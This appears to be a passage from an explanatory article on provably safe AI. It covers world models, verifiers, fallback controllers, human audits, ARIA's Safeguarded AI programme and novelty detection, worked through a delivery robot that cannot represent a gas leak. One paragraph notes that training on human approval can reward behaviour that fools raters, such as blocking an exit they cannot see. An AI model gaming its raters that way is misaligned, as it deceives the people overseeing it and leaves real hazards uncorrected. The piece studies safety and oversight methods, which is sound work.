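A model is less likely to be wrong if its predictions are less specific. For example, it can give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature instead of an exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour similarly. The model includes a range of things a person might do, such as stepping in any direction, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe for all of them.

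A cautious model can cover even an unknown cause, as long as it has a symbol for the effect. The designer could add a rule that on any trip, someone may be injured for an unlisted reason with a probability between 0 and 0.002. The real figure for gas, 0.001, falls within this range, so the guarantee now holds, with a bound of about 0.002. But the designer had to pick 0.002 without knowing about gas, and a guess of 0.0001 would have been too low. The rule also applies equally to the corridor and the courtyard, so it gives the robot no reason to detour. If the building's owner requires a limit of one in a million, the verifier will reject both routes.

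A more ambitious proposal is to build world models that mathematicians have verified against the laws of physics. Such a model could in principle represent gas molecules, but doing so would take immense computation. Someone would also have to include the leaking pipe in the description of the building.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want deployed systems to monitor whether the world model's predictions come true. If they don't, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching the system off instead may be dangerous, for example in a moving car. Developers can also limit a guarantee to a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or stop.

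The delivery robot's backup controller might stop the robot wherever it is. That would be sensible if a door had jammed, but in a corridor full of gas it would leave the robot where a spark could do the most harm. The designer would have judged stopping to be safe using the same model that omits gas. A monitor would also have to distinguish mornings with gas from mornings without it before the robot drove in, and the robot has no gas sensor.

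### People who audit the model

The remaining safeguard is human review. Dalrymple designed a programme on this approach, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, requires teams of people to audit the world models, so people must be able to read the modelling language. The language should also be what Dalrymple calls a meta-ontology, a general framework in which people and AI assistants can keep adding new kinds of things, instead of a fixed list. This is close to what McCarthy wanted from elaboration tolerance.

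A model is often easier to audit than the behaviour of the system that uses it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But an auditor can check each rule of chess against a rulebook, and no such book lists everything that matters in an office corridor. All four of the delivery robot's predicates are correct, so an auditor can find the problem only by thinking of a fifth.

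Simulations could help people think of a missing concept. Dalrymple proposes using people's reactions to simulated outcomes solely to identify safety properties that everyone forgot to specify.

1. The program simulates a plan that the verifier has approved, and people watch the result.
2. Someone objects that the robot waits in front of a fire exit.
3. The designer turns the objection into a formal rule that the robot must never block an exit.
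4. The verifier rejects every plan that breaks the new rule, and the AI system has to find another.

Training on human approval adjusts a system to get higher ratings from people who judge its behaviour. This rewards behaviour that looks good to the raters, which could include blocking an exit they can't see. In Dalrymple's scheme, the system instead searches for plans that meet the written specification, so fooling people doesn't help it. Some of the problem could return if designers repeated the four steps until nobody objected, because the surviving plans would include those whose faults people had overlooked.

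The scheme finds harms that the simulator can show but the specification doesn't forbid. If the simulator also lacks gas, viewers will see the robot drive down a clean corridor and deliver its parcel. A technician might still point out that the real corridor has a gas pipe, but would have to remember the pipe while watching a delivery in which nothing goes wrong.

### Will real-world models ever be good enough?

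Critics argue that these omissions are unavoidable outside a few closed, well-understood settings. They doubt that anyone can build a model of the real world that is both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to be useful, especially when the outcome depends on human psychology. Some also complain that supporters cite the dangers of general-purpose AI to argue that guarantees are necessary, but cite narrow applications to argue that they are feasible.

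Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This works for known unknowns, and for unknown causes of a harm the model has a symbol for, if the designer leaves a large enough margin.

Another reply is that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if a system can predict the world well enough to do that, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This is a reasonable point about deliberate harm, although people might not be able to read the system's model. It is much weaker for accidents, because the delivery robot can cause an explosion without any concept of gas.

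Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Relying on road tests or office trials does involve assumptions too, but a model makes explicit only what somebody has written into it. The delivery robot's model does not state that the corridor is free of gas, so an auditor reading the model would not find that assumption there to question.

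It makes sense to keep checking the model even when a system has a proof of safety, because the proof is conditional on the model. Critics also ask why such a system would need monitoring, but their objection is to the word "guarantee", which suggests more than a conditional proof establishes.

Supporters don't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Dalrymple looked for applications where scientists already understand the main processes and small differences in starting conditions don't make predictions unreliable. Candidates included electricity grids and supply chains.

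### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

ARIA's programme has since moved towards software. It originally aimed to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted system that would let another AI control something like an electricity grid only within proven limits. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning for this purpose. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

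ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, though it let existing projects finish. In one of these, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

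In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write and check proofs. Ammann's reasons include the pace of AI progress and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. As of late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme's budget at £59 million and lists eight new cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

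ARIA chose cybersecurity mainly because AI is making attacks easier and because results come faster in software than in physical systems. Software also suits proofs better, since programmers have written down every instruction and variable. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced components verified by proof, including the core of an operating system. They withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

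Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. If a proof relies on a model in which a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who flips the value electrically. Developers must therefore state what an attacker can and cannot do, but they will leave out any method of attack that nobody has thought of.

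As AI systems take over finding proofs, Ammann expects people to turn their attention to the specifications and assumptions, because confidence in the result will increasingly depend on them. The programme therefore funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It still plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve.

### Acting before anyone has the concept

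A safety proof gives no protection against a danger it omits, so a robot also needs some way to behave sensibly before anyone has identified the gap. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) distinguishes between what a system can represent, what its designer knows, and what is possible. Gas leaks fall between the first two for most designers, who know about them but left them out of the model.

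A larger model narrows that gap. Dietterich thinks large pretrained models, such as language models, can represent nearly everything that people know, but warns that what the models have learned may be unreliable.

Another option is a portfolio, which combines several methods in case one fails. Dietterich's 2016 presidential address gives the example of SATzilla, a program that works out whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. It first runs two solvers briefly, one of which solves 40–45% of a set of test problems within five seconds. A portfolio works well here because a program can easily check whether an assignment satisfies the formula.

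A delivery robot has no such check for safety. If three planners use the same four predicates, all three will approve the corridor. Three teams could instead build separate models. If each team had a 50% chance of leaving out gas, and their mistakes were independent, all three would leave it out 12.5% of the time. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they all work from the same floor plan. The robot should also let any one model veto a route, because in a majority vote two models without gas would overrule the only one that included it.

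### Measuring surprise

A robot can also watch for observations that its model considers unlikely. A standard measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability:

```
surprise = −log₂ P(observation)
```

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the observation was half as likely. Suppose the delivery robot can check three things by camera before each trip, and its records give these probabilities:

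| What the robot checks | Usual result | Unusual result |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor windows | Shut (0.95) | Open (0.05) |
| People in the corridor | Someone (0.8) | Nobody (0.2) |
| Courtyard | Quiet (0.9) | Crowded (0.1) |

If the three are independent, the usual combination has a probability of 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684 and a surprise of 0.55 bits. One morning, people smell gas, open the windows and gather in the courtyard. The probability of what the robot sees is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the surprise is 9.97 bits. With an alarm threshold of 9 bits, the robot would stop and ask for help. No other combination reaches 9 bits, so according to the model, false alarms should occur on one in 1,000 mornings.

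The score shows that the model explains the morning badly, but it doesn't identify the cause. A heatwave and a birthday party in the courtyard would also score 9.97 bits. The score also doesn't show which route is safer, since the crowd in the courtyard contributed to it. The robot has found a possible gap in its vocabulary, but a person still has to supply the word "gas".

If people haven't noticed the leak yet, the windows will probably be shut and the corridor busy, so the surprise will be the usual 0.55 bits. The alarm can also stop working over time if the robot updates its records. If people notice half of all leaks before the robot sets off, the three signs will appear together on about 0.6% of mornings. Once the robot has learned how often they coincide, the combination will have a surprise of only 7.4 bits, which is below the threshold.

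Detectors that work on images or other complex data face a harder task. Dietterich's group trained one on the letters A and B and tested whether it could recognise C to Z as new. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the familiar ones. For the delivery robot, even such a poor detector could be useful if its sensors picked up some trace of the gas. The costs below assume that the robot takes the courtyard after every alarm, and that the courtyard is safe:

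| What the robot does | Leaks missed | False alarms on clean mornings | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the corridor | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Uses the alarm with three signs | 50% | 0.1% | 5.03 |
| Uses a detector as poor as the one for letters | 5% | 50% | 3.02 |
| Always takes the courtyard | 0% | 100% | 5 |

The alarm with three signs does no better than always taking the courtyard, because each missed leak is as bad as 200 detours. The poor detector does better despite its many false alarms.

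Some detectors also miss added features. Dietterich reports evidence that image classifiers often flag a new object because it lacks familiar features, not because they detect new ones. Such a classifier would still label an elephant with wings as an elephant. A detector that works this way would also miss gas in a corridor, because the corridor still has all its normal features.

A system can also miss a danger because it records only what happened. In another of Dietterich's examples, a pedestrian sees a self-driving car coming and jumps out of the way. The car kept the required two metres from everyone, so it registers no problem. To learn from the near miss, it would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

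Dietterich notes that surprises often don't show up in an organisation's usual sensor readings or reports. Organisations with good safety records treat small anomalies as symptoms of a fault they haven't found yet, and in a crisis they let the person with the most relevant expertise decide. After a new kind of hazard appears, engineers may need to define new state variables and add sensors, so Dietterich recommends keeping the whole design process on standby. In the office building, this would mean the technician who smells gas knows whom to tell, and someone is ready to extend the robot's model.
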